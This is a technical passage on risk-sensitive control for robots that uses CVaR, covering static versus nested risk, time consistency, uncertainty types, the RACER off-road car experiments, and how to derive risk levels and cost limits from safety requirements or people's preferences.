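For a robot in a crowd, the same thing can happen within a fraction of a second. Suppose two pedestrians stand 2 m apart and the robot is to pass midway between them while keeping 70 cm from each, which leaves 30 cm to spare on either side. If the error in each distance is normal with a standard deviation of 15 cm, the CVaR constraint requires a spare distance of $15k$ cm. This is 29.8 cm at $\alpha = 0.06$ and 30.9 cm at $\alpha = 0.05$, so the robot may go through at $\alpha = 0.06$ but not at $\alpha = 0.05$.

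Wang and colleagues analyse this problem for a safety filter, a layer that alters a proposed action as little as possible to keep the robot safe. They give each position a safety value $h$, for example the squared distance to an obstacle minus the square of the required distance. At every step, the average of the next $h$ over its worst fraction $\alpha$ must be at least a fixed share of the current $h$. Lowering the risk level $\alpha$ lowers that average for every possible action, so the set of permitted actions can only shrink and may become empty. Raising $\alpha$ enlarges the set but lets the robot move closer to people. *DiffCVaR* (2026) similarly criticises filters with a fixed level, because a conservative setting can make a robot overly cautious in dense crowds.

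If the robot can stay at its starting point at zero cost, staying there always satisfies the constraint, but it may be the only solution. In a crowd, standing still may not satisfy the constraint, because a pedestrian can walk towards a stationary robot. Wang and colleagues accept that there may be no action that satisfies the constraint, even at the highest risk level a designer allows.

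## Choosing the cost, the period and the uncertainty that the level covers

A risk level applies to a random number, which in most of the examples so far was the total cost of one run, drawn from a known distribution. Requirements for real machines are often less specific. For example, "The robot operates at $\alpha = 0.1$" could refer to damage per second, per delivery or per year, and the uncertainty could be in how pedestrians move or in what the designer doesn't know about the floor. These interpretations can lead to different controllers.

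### The cost

A tail average treats a cost of 16 as four times as bad as a cost of 4, so the way cost is measured can change which policy looks safer. Suppose that in the worst tenth of their runs, robot A always hits something at 6 m/s, while robot B hits something at 2 m/s half the time and at 9 m/s the other half. If the cost is impact speed, CVaR at 0.1 is 6 for A and 5.5 for B, so B looks safer. If the cost is speed squared, which is proportional to impact energy, the values are 36 and 42.5, so A looks safer. Majumdar and Pavone avoid this ambiguity by requiring costs to be in money, such as the price of repairs, before they state their axioms. Many engineering costs, such as squared tracking error, have no monetary interpretation.

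The designer also has to decide how to combine costs from different moments. A robot that spends ten steps 1 cm too close to a person has the same total violation as one that spends a single step 10 cm too close, but its peak violation is a tenth as large. If the total is discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step, harm fifty steps ahead counts for only 8% of its full cost, so the total mostly reflects the near future.

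### The period

Over a long period, good and bad trips offset each other. Suppose the cost of a trip is roughly normal with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, and trips are independent. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the CVaR is 15.3 for a single trip and about 1,053 for a block of 100 trips, or 10.5 per trip. A designer who applies the level to blocks of 100 trips is therefore almost risk-neutral about any one of them. Banks usually state the period together with the level. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian, 2011) gives the typical case as a 10-day VaR at the 1% level, calculated as if the portfolio stayed the same throughout.

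Caps on the probability of a violation need a period as well. *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) plans a car's motion over a scenario tree, which branches wherever another driver might make a different decision, and distinguishes three places to put the cap. With a cap of 1% and a plan of 50 steps, they work out as follows:

- A cap on the whole plan allows a violation in at most 1% of runs.
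- A cap on each time step allows up to 50%, because the violations at different steps may fall in different runs.
- A cap at each node of the tree, meaning each situation the car might reach, allows up to 39.5%, because at least $0.99^{50} = 60.5\%$ of runs stay free of violations.

Unlike the cap at each node, the cap on each time step also allows the car to get into a situation where a collision is certain, as long as this happens in no more than 1% of runs.

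### Static, nested and reapplied risk

Designers can apply CVaR to a run in three ways. Static risk applies it once, to the total cost of the run as seen from the start. Nested risk works backwards from the last step, and at every step takes the CVaR of the risk that follows:

$$c_0 + \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(c_1 + \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(c_2 + \cdots)\big).$$

Each inner CVaR is calculated for the state the controller has reached by then. The third way, common in controllers that replan, is to apply the same level at every decision to the whole distribution of remaining cost, regardless of what has already happened.

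Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, compare the three on small decision trees. The trees' outcomes are payoffs, and subtracting each payoff from 2 turns it into a cost without changing any choice. At the start, the controller can abort, at a cost of 6, or continue. Continuing costs nothing with probability 0.9 and leads to a fork with probability 0.1. At the fork, the controller can choose a safe option that costs 2 or a gamble that costs 1 with probability 0.9 and 4 with probability 0.1.

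Let $\alpha = 0.1$. At the start, the worst tenth of possible runs are exactly those that reach the fork. Planning to gamble there gives a CVaR of $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 4 = 1.3$, and planning to take the safe option gives a CVaR of 2, so the gamble has the lower static risk. A controller that reapplies the level at the fork considers only the worst tenth of outcomes from there, which cost 4 for the gamble and 2 for the safe option. It therefore starts out planning to gamble but switches to the safe option when it reaches the fork.

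Nested risk also leads to the safe option in this tree. To distinguish it from static and reapplied risk, Gagne and Dayan add a remote disaster. Either choice at the fork now has a 10% chance of starting a chain of two more one-in-ten events, which ends in a cost of 7. The disaster has a probability of 1 in 1,000 from the fork and 1 in 10,000 from the start, so it barely affects static or reapplied risk. Under nested risk, the worst 10% of outcomes at the last link of the chain cost 7, so the link before it also has a risk of 7, and so on back to the start. Continuing then has a risk of 7 and aborting a risk of 6.

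| How $\alpha = 0.1$ applies | At the start | At the fork |
|---|---|---|
| Static | continue | gamble |
| Reapplied | continue | safe option |
| Nested | abort | – |

They found the same split in a simulated grid at $\alpha = 0.18$. The controller starts in the top left corner and can head right for a goal worth 3 or left to quit at a loss of 2. Each move may slip downwards, and falling off the bottom loses 15. Moves to the right slip twice as often. Under static risk, the controller heads for the goal from every cell. Under reapplied risk, it sets out for the goal but turns back if it slips to a lower row. Under nested risk, it quits at once. All three give the same policy at $\alpha = 1$ and as $\alpha$ approaches 0, so the choice between them matters most at the intermediate levels that designers tend to use.

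### How nesting compounds

CVaR can be read as the worst-case expected cost when an adversary may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to $1/\alpha$. With nested CVaR, the adversary can apply that factor again at every step. At $\alpha = 0.9$, which looks nearly risk-neutral, the adversary can multiply the probability of a 50-step path by up to $(1/0.9)^{50} \approx 194$. Static CVaR would allow the same factor at a level of about 0.005.

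The figure of 194 is an upper limit, and the adversary reaches it only on a path where things go wrong at every step. How much nesting adds in practice depends on how harm arises. The table compares two kinds of harm over 50 steps. A crash has a 0.1% chance of happening at each step, incurs a cost of 1 and ends the run. Scrapes happen independently, with a 10% chance at each step, and each incurs a cost of 1.

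| Harm | Mean | Static, 0.9 | Nested, 0.9 | Static, 0.1 | Nested, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One crash | 0.049 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Repeated scrapes | 5 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 9.0 | 50 |

For repeated scrapes at a level of 0.1, nested risk equals the cost of scraping at every step, an outcome with a probability of $10^{-50}$. For the crash at the same level, nested risk is lower than static risk. The adversary can apply its factor to a crash only once, and the cap on each step prevents it from concentrating more of its budget there. Iancu and colleagues note more generally that applying a risk measure at every step can give a higher or lower figure than applying it once, and that this holds for CVaR too.

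*Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) shows how the two kinds of harm compound. If every step brings a gain of 1 with probability 0.9 and a loss of 1 otherwise, adding steps improves the prospect under static risk but worsens it under nested risk at any level below 0.2, where each step has a negative value of its own. When the danger is a constant chance of termination, nesting divides that chance by $\alpha$, so at $\alpha = 0.1$ a hazard of 5% per step counts as 50%.

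The effect of a nested level also depends on how often the controller acts. If an engineer doubles the control frequency, 50 steps become 100, and the maximum factor at a level of 0.9 rises from 194 to about 38,000. Keeping it at 194 requires a level of $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.95$. The effect also depends on the length of the plan. *Risk-averse model predictive control* (2017) solves a nested problem over a limited horizon at every time step and applies only the first action. With a horizon of ten steps, a level of 0.9 allows a factor of at most 2.9, the same as a static level of 0.35.

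### Time consistency

Under a time-consistent risk measure, a plan that is no riskier than another in every possible later situation is also no riskier now. Static CVaR is not time-consistent, as Majumdar and Pavone show with a tree at $\alpha = 2/3$. A simple numerical example shows the same effect. Each cost is the excess over an acceptable amount, so a plan is acceptable if its CVaR is at most zero. The run first reaches one of two equally likely states, each with three equally likely outcomes.

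| Assessed from | Possible costs | Costs in the tail | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| First state | 2, −3, −3 | 2, −3 | −0.5 |
| Second state | 8, −9, −9 | 8, −9 | −0.5 |
| Start | all six | 8, 2, −3, −3 | 1 |

The controller rejects the plan at the start, although it would accept the plan in either of the states that can follow. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) gives an example with such a tree, in which the only available policy violates the risk constraint at the start but satisfies it in every later state.

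Chow and Pavone call such behaviour irrational. That seems too strong for this tree, since the assessments average over different sets of outcomes and each is correct for its own set. Their example with variance is more troubling. The first step has a cost of 0 or 10 with equal probability and the second has a cost of 10, so the total is 10 or 20, with a variance of 25. If the limit on variance is below 25, the controller has to switch to a policy that deliberately incurs a cost of 20 in the second step whenever the first step's cost was 0. The total is then always 20, so its variance is zero.

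Inconsistency can also make a controller break a limit that its plan satisfied. *Safety-Aware Optimal Control of Stochastic Systems Using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2018) considers a CVaR limit on how far a system strays from a target set. A plan that meets the limit at the start may violate it when the controller reassesses the risk with newer information. One remedy is to commit to the original plan. The other, which the paper adopts, is to impose the limit at every stage on the risk assessed with the information available by then.

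### How the level shifts during a run

A controller can stay consistent with a static assessment if it changes its level during the run. In the six-outcome tree, the tail assessed at the start contains all three outcomes of the first state but only the worst outcome of the second. The controller must therefore use a level of 1 in the first state and 1/3 in the second. These average 2/3, the level at the start.

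*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* states the general rule, called the CVaR decomposition theorem. The level in the next state is the current level times the factor by which the adversary multiplies that state's probability. In the fork example, the adversary multiplies the probability of reaching the fork by ten, so the level there rises from 0.1 to 1. The controller then compares expected costs of 1.3 and 2 and takes the gamble as planned.

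So the level rises after bad luck and falls after good luck. A controller that starts at 0.3 and faces a 5% hazard at each step must lower its level to $(0.3 - 0.05)/0.95 \approx 0.26$ if it survives the first step, and to 0.22 if it survives the second. In a simulated grid with a lava pit along the bottom edge, Gagne and Dayan found that a static controller takes a riskier route early on and stays further from the pit once it has survived.

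The rise after bad luck is hard to defend for a machine among people. In the first grid, the static controller keeps heading for the goal along the bottom row, right beside the drop. If it had started in that row at the same level, it would have quit. The reason is that runs which slip to the bottom row already belong to the tail, and pressing on improves the average of that tail. A pedestrian who meets a robot after a bad start to its run would bear a higher risk for the sake of an average taken over other runs. (Deliberate changes of level in response to crowding or sensor quality are a different matter, since they follow from the danger at hand.)

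*Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) describes a second way to apply a static level. If the threshold $z$ in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula is held fixed, minimising CVaR amounts to minimising the expected excess of total cost over $z$. This is an ordinary decision problem as long as the controller keeps track of the cost so far. An outer search then finds the best $z$. In either approach, the controller needs a record of how the run has gone as well as the current state of the world.

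### Dynamic programs that overrate policies

In 2015 Chow, Tamar and colleagues published an algorithm that treats the shifting risk level as part of the state and works backwards by dynamic programming. It was meant to give the best static policy for every starting level at once. Many later methods built on it before Hau and colleagues (2023) found decision problems for which it returns a suboptimal policy.

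*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* traces the fault to policies that react to the level. With such a policy, the adversary can't raise the probability of a state without also raising the level there, which may change the action. The algorithm then searches over fewer adversaries than the definition of CVaR allows, so it may overestimate how well the policy performs in the tail. The decomposition theorem is correct for a policy that doesn't react to the level.

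The paper gives an example with $\alpha = 0.5$ in which the run reaches one of two states with equal probability. In the first state, the computed policy takes action 1 if the level is above 0.5 and action 2 otherwise. The algorithm leaves the level at 0.5, so the policy takes action 2. But with action 2, the worst half of all runs is exactly those that pass through the first state. Counting all of them requires a level of 1 there, which would have made the policy take action 1. No assignment of levels satisfies both conditions, so the algorithm's figure for this policy is too optimistic.

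In the same small problem, no single policy is best for all starting levels. The best choice in the first state is action 2 for a starting level of 0.25, action 3 for 0.5 and action 1 for 0.75. In all three cases the shifted level on arrival is 0.5, and one policy can't take three different actions at the same state and level. The paper advises training a separate policy for each level of interest. Moghimi and Ku still use the decomposition, but only to work out which levels an already optimised policy implies at later stages.

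The obstacle experiment by Chow, Tamar and colleagues is still valid evidence about the policies they ran, because the counts come from simulated runs. But the policy they computed for $\alpha = 0.11$ may not be the best one for that level.

### Choosing between static and nested risk

The main advantage of static risk is that people can interpret and check it. A tester can record many complete runs and average the costs of the worst tenth. No such procedure exists for a nested risk figure. Iancu and colleagues point out that someone has to specify a risk measure for every future moment, and that even if the same measure is used each time, the combined result has no simple relation to that measure. Managers they spoke to also suspected that nested figures were too conservative.

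With nested risk, the controller's later choices agree with its earlier ones, and dynamic programming solves the problem correctly. The controller is also as careful around people it meets late in a run as around those it meets early. Majumdar and Pavone recommend nesting for sequential tasks because of its consistency, but they concede that the result is harder to interpret.

If a constraint limits nested risk, a fixed risk level isn't enough for consistency, because the limit also has to change during the run. Chow and Pavone give each possible next state its own limit, so that the current cost plus the nested risk of those limits stays within the current limit. Suppose the current limit is 10, the current step has a cost of 3, and two next states are equally likely. At $\alpha = 2/3$, the worse state has a weight of 0.75, so it can have a limit of 8 and the other state a limit of 4, because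 $3 + 0.75 \times 8 + 0.25 \times 4 = 10$. If the controller kept the limit at 10 in both states, it might violate the starting constraint.

Reapplied risk is the easiest to build but the hardest to justify in theory. Moghimi and Ku note that using a fixed risk measure at every step produces policies that are optimal for neither static nor nested risk. Such a controller may still be safe, but its nominal level is little guide to how bad its worst runs will be. It makes sense to state and test the requirement as static risk, and to treat a nested or reapplied level inside the controller as a tuning parameter, adjusted until complete runs pass the test.

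### Randomness in the world and ignorance of the model

After fixing the cost and period, the designer still has to choose which uncertainty the tail covers. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* distinguishes two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the world, such as which way a pedestrian turns, and would remain even with a perfect model. Epistemic uncertainty is incomplete knowledge of the model, such as not knowing how slippery a floor is, and shrinks with more data.

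Suppose a floor's friction could take any of ten equally plausible values, and a crash has a cost of 100. Controller P crashes in 3% of runs at every friction value. Controller Q crashes in 1% of runs at nine of the values and in 20% at the tenth. The risk level is 0.1 throughout.

| What the tail covers | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (expected cost) | 3 | 2.9 |
| Randomness only | 30 | 19 |
| Ignorance only | 3 | 20 |
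| Both | 30 | 29 |

If the tail covers only randomness, the calculation averages the CVaRs at the ten friction values. If the tail covers only ignorance, the calculation takes the worst tenth of the expected costs at those values. With a cost limit of 25, controller P passes only if the tail covers ignorance alone. Controller Q passes if the tail covers either kind of uncertainty alone. Neither passes if the tail covers both.

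Ignorance deserves particular attention in a fleet. Random crashes average out over thousands of runs, but if the friction really has the tenth value, every robot running Q on such a floor crashes in a fifth of its runs. The separate figures also help in deciding how to respond to a failed test. Measuring the friction can reduce the part of the tail that comes from ignorance without changing the controller, but reducing the part that comes from randomness requires a different policy.

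*Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (Lin, Ren and Zhou, 2021) takes an expectation over the world's randomness and applies a nested CVaR only to the unknown parameters, whose plausible values it updates after each observation. Nesting can overstate the risk when the unknown parameter is fixed, as an example from Iancu and colleagues shows. Two events each go up or down, and a cost of 100 arises if they differ. The probability of "up" is either 0.4 or 0.6, but it is the same for both events, so the expected cost is 48 under either value. After an "up", the worse value is 0.4, and after a "down", it is 0.6. The expected cost is then 60 in both cases. Nested worst-case assessment therefore puts the risk at 60 from the outset, as if the probability could change between the two events. Updating on observations, as Lin and colleagues do, can reduce this effect by making some values less plausible.

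### An off-road car with disagreeing critics

Stachowicz and Levine (2024), in *RACER*, apply a single risk level to both kinds of uncertainty. They trained a one-tenth-scale car to drive fast over uneven ground, with a reward for speed towards the next checkpoint. Several neural networks, called distributional critics, each predict the full distribution of future return for an action. Each critic's distribution represents randomness, and disagreement between the critics represents ignorance. The method pools the predictions into one distribution and trains the policy to maximise that distribution's CVaR. The level is reapplied at each decision, because the policy doesn't depend on the return so far.

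Pooling the critics' predictions makes the tail sensitive to a single critic that predicts a bad outcome. If four critics predict a return of 100 with certainty and a fifth predicts an even chance of 100 or of 0 after a rollover, the pooled mean is still 90. The average of the critics' separate CVaRs at 0.1 is 80. In the pooled distribution, a return of 0 has a probability of 10%, so the CVaR is 0. Stachowicz and Levine prove that the pooled CVaR is never higher than the average of the separate ones. In a simulated rollover they show, only one critic predicted the danger, and the mean stayed high while the CVaR dropped sharply.

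The method has two further safeguards. It trains the critics to be uncertain about actions beyond those the car has tried, and it starts with a low speed limit that rises only while doing so improves the CVaR. In simulation, five training runs of 250,000 steps for each method gave these average results:

| Method | Rollovers, flat | Speed, flat (m/s) | Rollovers, bumpy | Speed, bumpy (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
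| Standard risk-neutral training | 287 | 5.9 | 363 | 4.2 |
| RACER without its treatment of ignorance | 122 | 6.1 | 165 | 4.6 |
| RACER without the adaptive speed limit | 108 | 6.9 | 152 | 4.7 |
| RACER | 69 | 6.8 | 100 | 4.6 |

Accounting for ignorance cut rollovers by about 40%, but more than half of the total reduction from the risk-neutral baseline was achieved without it. On the real car, RACER had two failures during training, both at 2 m/s or less, while the baseline had four, two of them above 2 m/s. RACER also ended up faster, at 3.3 m/s compared with 2.9 m/s. The failure counts are too small to be strong evidence on their own, but they are consistent with the simulation results.

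In simulation, a level of about 0.1, which the paper labels 0.9, gave faster driving and far fewer failures than risk-neutral training, but speed dropped sharply at 0.05 and below. Stachowicz and Levine suggest that frequent crashes during training spoil the critics' estimates, so caution while the car is learning can improve speed as well as safety.

All these failures occurred during training, when uncertainty from limited data is greatest. As data accumulate, the critics increasingly agree, and the same risk level then covers mostly randomness. A tail over an ensemble or over simulator parameters still leaves out any danger that none of the models produces, and ensemble members trained on the same data can all miss the same danger. Stachowicz and Levine don't present their method as the kind of safety constraint that a full-size autonomous vehicle would need.

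### What a specification must state

A requirement that names a risk level should also state:

- the cost, its unit, and whether it is a total, a peak or a discounted sum
- the cost limit
- what begins and ends a run, and how often each starting situation occurs
- whether the level applies once, at every replanning or in nested form, with the time step and horizon if it is nested
- which random events the tail covers, and which unknown parameters, with their plausible values and weights
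- whether the level is the share of outcomes in the average or the share left out

For a delivery robot, such a requirement might read: "Each run is one delivery of at most 20 minutes, with addresses drawn from last year's log. The total cost of repairs and injury claims per run, averaged over the costliest tenth of runs, must not exceed 50 euros. Pedestrian movement, wheel slip and floor friction vary between runs, with friction drawn from the attached table." A tester can check this in a simulator by drawing a delivery and a friction value for each run, then averaging the costliest tenth. The test is the same whether the controller uses nested risk at 0.95, reapplied risk at 0.2 or no risk measure.

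## Turning a safety requirement into a risk level and a cost limit

The delivery robot's specification already contained a risk level (the costliest tenth of runs) and a cost limit (50 euros). Few requirements are written this way. A customer or regulator is more likely to specify a rate, such as at most one serious collision per 100,000 hours of operation, and the designer then has to find a pair $(\alpha, d)$ that expresses it.

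### Harm of a single severity

If a mission lasts 0.1 hours, 100,000 hours contain a million missions, so the requirement allows one serious collision per million missions. Let a mission with a serious collision cost 1 and every other mission cost 0. When collisions are rarer than $\alpha$, CVaR is the collision probability $p$ divided by $\alpha$, and the constraint becomes

$$p \le \alpha d = 10^{-6}.$$

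The pairs $(1, 10^{-6})$, $(0.01, 10^{-4})$ and $(10^{-5}, 0.1)$ all impose this rule. The pair $(10^{-6}, 1)$ has the same product but imposes no limit, because a mission's cost cannot exceed 1. Because the risk level adds nothing here, the designer may as well set $\alpha = 1$ and limit the expected cost.

A lower $\alpha$ can still serve as a safety margin against an inaccurate simulator. If the designer keeps $d$ at $10^{-6}$ and lowers $\alpha$ to 0.1, the simulated collision probability must be at most one in ten million. Dividing $d$ by ten instead would have the same effect.

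Structural engineers often start instead from a quantity that varies by degree, such as the load on a beam. *Distributionally Robust Shape and Topology Optimization* (2025) replaces a cap on the probability of failure with a CVaR constraint. The risk level $\alpha$ is the permitted failure probability, and the limit $d$ is the failure threshold. For the robot, the cost would be impact speed, $d$ would be the speed at which a collision becomes serious, and $\alpha$ would be one in a million.

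This derives the level from the requirement, but the constraint then depends on the average of the worst millionth of missions, which is only ten missions in a simulation of ten million. Chaudhuri, Kramer and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization*, prefer CVaR because it reflects severity, but they concede that the plain probability cap has an advantage. Unlike CVaR, it stays the same whether the engineer writes the margin as load minus strength or as load divided by strength.

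### Harm of several severities

The risk level matters more when some harms are much worse than others. Suppose 5% of design A's runs have a contact with a cost of 1, and 0.05% of design B's runs have an accident with a cost of 100.

| $\alpha$ | CVaR of A | CVaR of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.0005 | 1 | 100 |

The two designs look identical at risk levels from 0.05 to 1, because both tails still contain all the harm. Only a level below 0.05, the frequency of the more common harm, distinguishes the severities.

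At $\alpha = 0.01$, A meets a CVaR limit of 2 and B does not. But a robot that makes a contact with a cost of 1 in every run would also meet the limit, since its CVaR is 1. A strict risk level therefore needs a second limit, such as one on the mean number of contacts.

The designer can set the limit $d$ from the highest tolerable frequency of serious harm. If one robot can cause both kinds of harm, and minor contacts are common enough to fill the rest of the tail, its CVaR is $1 + 99p/\alpha$, where $p$ is the probability of an accident costing 100. Tolerating one such accident in 10,000 runs gives $d = 1.99$ at $\alpha = 0.01$, or about 1.5 at $\alpha = 0.02$. Again, more than one pair of $\alpha$ and $d$ permits the same accident rate, so the designer should record the tolerable frequency alongside the chosen pair.

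### A procedure for the first pair

| Step | Kind of choice |
|---|---|
| Convert the required rate into a probability per run | Engineering |
| Give each kind of harm a cost | Value judgement, apart from items with a market price |
| Set the highest tolerable frequency of the most serious harm | Value judgement |
| Estimate how often each harm occurs with an existing controller | Engineering |
| For one severity, set $\alpha = 1$; for several, set $\alpha$ below the frequency of the commoner harm; then calculate $d$ | Engineering |
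| Lower $\alpha$ to allow for errors in the model, leaving $d$ as it is | Engineering, though how much doubt to cover is partly a value judgement |
| Repeat the calculation at neighbouring levels and see whether the preferred controller changes | Engineering |

In the example with accidents and contacts, if the model may understate accident probabilities by half, $\alpha$ would have to be 0.005, with $d$ still at 1.99. This lowers the permitted accident rate in simulation to one in 20,000.

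The risk level and cost limit are only a starting point, because the controller's internal setting may need further adjustment before complete runs meet the requirement. *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (2026) automates this adjustment for a controller that minimises expected cost plus a weighted CVaR term. After each attempt, the method counts violations in a new set of simulated scenarios, because reusing the old ones would favour weights that happen to suit them. It then changes the weight until a high-confidence bound on the violation probability falls within an accepted band. Increasing the weight eventually has little effect, because the remaining uncertainty about the system can keep the violation probability from falling further. The designer then needs better data about the system.

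The procedure takes the tolerable frequency as given, and there is no standard way to find it. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), which describes training one model to work at many risk levels, reports that no field using CVaR appears to have a generally accepted method for choosing $\alpha$. Designers usually follow a regulation or compare several values, and studies of energy systems often use levels between 0.1 and 0.01. A designer can take the number from a required failure rate, like the official criteria for automated vehicles, but this doesn't show why that rate is acceptable.

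### Pricing harm in money

Majumdar and Pavone's imaginary certification agency offers one possible justification for a risk level. Each risk level corresponds to a sum of money that the robot's owner must deposit, so people can debate the sum instead of an abstract fraction. The idea of a deposit comes from finance. Royset (2022) recounts in *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* that risk measures began as a way to calculate the reserves that banks and insurers need against losses.

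Let one unit of cost be 1,000 euros. For a single run of design B, the deposit is 50 euros at $\alpha = 1$, 5,000 euros at $\alpha = 0.01$ and 100,000 euros at $\alpha = 0.0005$. The 5,000-euro deposit is not needed in 1,999 runs out of 2,000 and falls 95,000 euros short in the remaining run. An agency that wants the deposit to cover every accident must choose a risk level of 0.0005 or lower.

For a fleet that makes 10,000 independent runs, however, the owner can expect five accidents costing 500,000 euros in total, and a deposit of 1.1 million euros would cover them with a probability above 99%. That is 110 euros per run, about twice the mean cost. The deposit argument therefore supports a very strict risk level for an owner with one robot and a nearly risk-neutral one for an owner with a large fleet, even though a pedestrian faces the same danger from either owner's robot on any given run.

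Measuring harm in money also requires putting a price on injury. The deposit ensures that the owner can pay compensation, but being able to pay doesn't give the owner the right to injure people. And because the agency's attitude to risk determines the size of the deposit, the argument doesn't justify that attitude, though it does make it easier to discuss.

### Learning the level from people

Another option, which Majumdar and Pavone suggest, is to learn how people evaluate risk in the same application and have the robot do the same. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, tried this with ten people in a driving simulator. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the costs that would explain someone's actions. It usually assumes that people minimise expected cost, but this version also estimates a risk measure.

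Participants followed an erratic car as closely as they could without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car randomly carried on, accelerated or braked, each with probability 0.3, or changed lanes, with probability 0.1. Participants knew the possible manoeuvres but not the probabilities. The method used one minute of driving to estimate how much each person cared about distance, relative speed and smoothness, and which probabilities the person seemed to be guarding against. It then predicted the person's behaviour in another minute of driving.

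One highly risk-averse participant stayed about six car lengths behind, and the method predicted this person's following distance 22% more accurately than a risk-neutral model did. For a participant who stayed about three lengths behind and showed no sign of risk aversion, the improvement was under 3%. The method clearly detects a difference between drivers, but it is less clear that the difference is in their risk level.

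The cautious participant drove as if the leading car would brake with a probability of between 0.5 and 0.85. CVaR can't fully explain this range, because the set of distributions it guards against always includes the original one, which gives braking a probability of 0.3. If braking is the worst outcome, a CVaR level of about 0.35 raises that probability to the upper limit of 0.85. The driver may simply have misjudged how often the other car braked. Another participant seemed to consider braking very unlikely and to be unsure about acceleration instead. A robot that copied either driver would copy their possibly mistaken beliefs along with their attitude to risk.

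People's risk aversion also varies too much to set a common risk level. Gagne and Dayan fitted a value of $\alpha$ to each of 792 people who played 200 rounds of a two-stage gambling game. After a penalty for the extra parameters, a risk-averse model fitted about 40% of them better than a risk-neutral one, and many of those people had an $\alpha$ below 0.2. The risk-neutral model was preferable for the other 60%.

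Ignoring risk aversion can also cause errors when a robot learns what people want. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) used simulated users, not human participants, to compare a robot's possible actions near pedestrians. When these users gave extra weight to rare bad outcomes, a learner that assumed they were risk-neutral misestimated what they valued and chose worse actions. A learner that also estimated their attitude to risk did better, but it did worse than the simpler learner when the users were risk-neutral.

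Asking people directly seems simpler, and *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (2023) takes that approach. In principle, one answer is enough to set the risk level $\alpha$. If someone would accept a sure cost of at most 2 to avoid a 0.05% chance of a cost of 100, then $0.05/\alpha = 2$, so $\alpha = 0.025$. But a second question may give a different level.

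Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, describe a well-known case from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain 1 million dollars to a bet with an 89% chance of 1 million, a 10% chance of 5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of 5 million to an 11% chance of 1 million. If we apply CVaR to the winnings, the first preference requires a level below 0.9025 and the second a level above it. A weighted average of CVaRs at several levels can produce both preferences, but the designer then has to justify several numbers instead of one. Clatterbuck and colleagues also report that different ways of asking people about their preferences give inconsistent results, and that hypothetical choices don't predict actual ones.

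If nobody can defend a single level, the designer can work with a range. *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2026) treats the weighting of outcomes as uncertain and evaluates each action over a set of possible weightings. CVaR never falls as $\alpha$ falls, so with CVaR alone, taking the worst case over a range of levels is the same as using the lowest level in the range, and the most cautious participant would set the level for everyone.

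Members of expert panels and public surveys can discuss evidence and hear from the people who would bear the harm. But few people can say what a risk level of 0.05 would mean for a robot compared with 0.01. It is better to ask them how often a serious injury would be tolerable and how many minor contacts would be as bad as one injury. These are the two value judgements in the procedure, and an engineer can calculate the risk level and cost limit from the answers.

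### Harsher costs or a lower level

A designer who wants fewer severe accidents can also keep a risk-neutral objective and raise the cost of severe harm. If design B's accident costs 500 instead of 100, the expected costs are 0.05 for A and 0.25 for B, the same one-to-five ratio that the original costs give at $\alpha = 0.01$.

With this approach, standard training methods work unchanged, and nobody has to choose between static and nested risk. It also works for harm that is rarer than any practical risk level, where lowering $\alpha$ would not change how two designs rank. Another advantage is that the designer has to state openly how many minor contacts count as one injury.

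Majumdar and Pavone warn against "cost function hacking", in which the designer keeps adjusting costs until the robot behaves as desired. The costs then no longer measure anything in the real world. A 100-euro repair should enter the cost function as 100 euros, regardless of the designer's attitude to risk.

Assigning a fixed cost to each event also can't express a dislike of harm that accumulates in one run. Suppose one robot makes one contact in 10% of its runs, and another makes ten contacts in 1% of its runs. Both average 0.1 contacts per run, so their expected costs are equal whatever the cost per contact. The CVaR at 0.01 is 1 contact for the first robot and 10 for the second.

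A designer could instead apply a steeper scale to the total cost of the run, but such scales are hard to control. For example, suppose an exponential scale makes the controller mildly cautious, so that it would accept a sure cost of up to 1.1 to avoid an even chance of 0 or 2. On the same scale, it would accept a sure cost of about 62 to avoid a 0.05% chance of 100. A CVaR controller with the same mild preference has a level of 0.91 and would accept only 0.055. Singh and colleagues cite a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin showing that, with any fixed scale of this kind, slight aversion to moderate risks leads to extreme aversion to large ones.

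The two approaches also handle model error differently. A lower risk level allows for underestimates of any outcome's probability, a property of CVaR that *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) also derives. Multiplying the cost of an accident by five allows for a fivefold underestimate of its probability, but only for the kinds of accident whose cost the designer raised.

Singh and colleagues argue from their driving data that costs alone are not enough to explain behaviour. They fitted the risk-neutral model's cost weights freely, and for the cautious participant the weights were similar to the risk-sensitive model's, yet the risk-neutral model predicted behaviour much less well. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the risk-neutral model was also restricted to the true probabilities, which the participants didn't know. Part of the risk-sensitive model's advantage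 may come from modelling their beliefs better.

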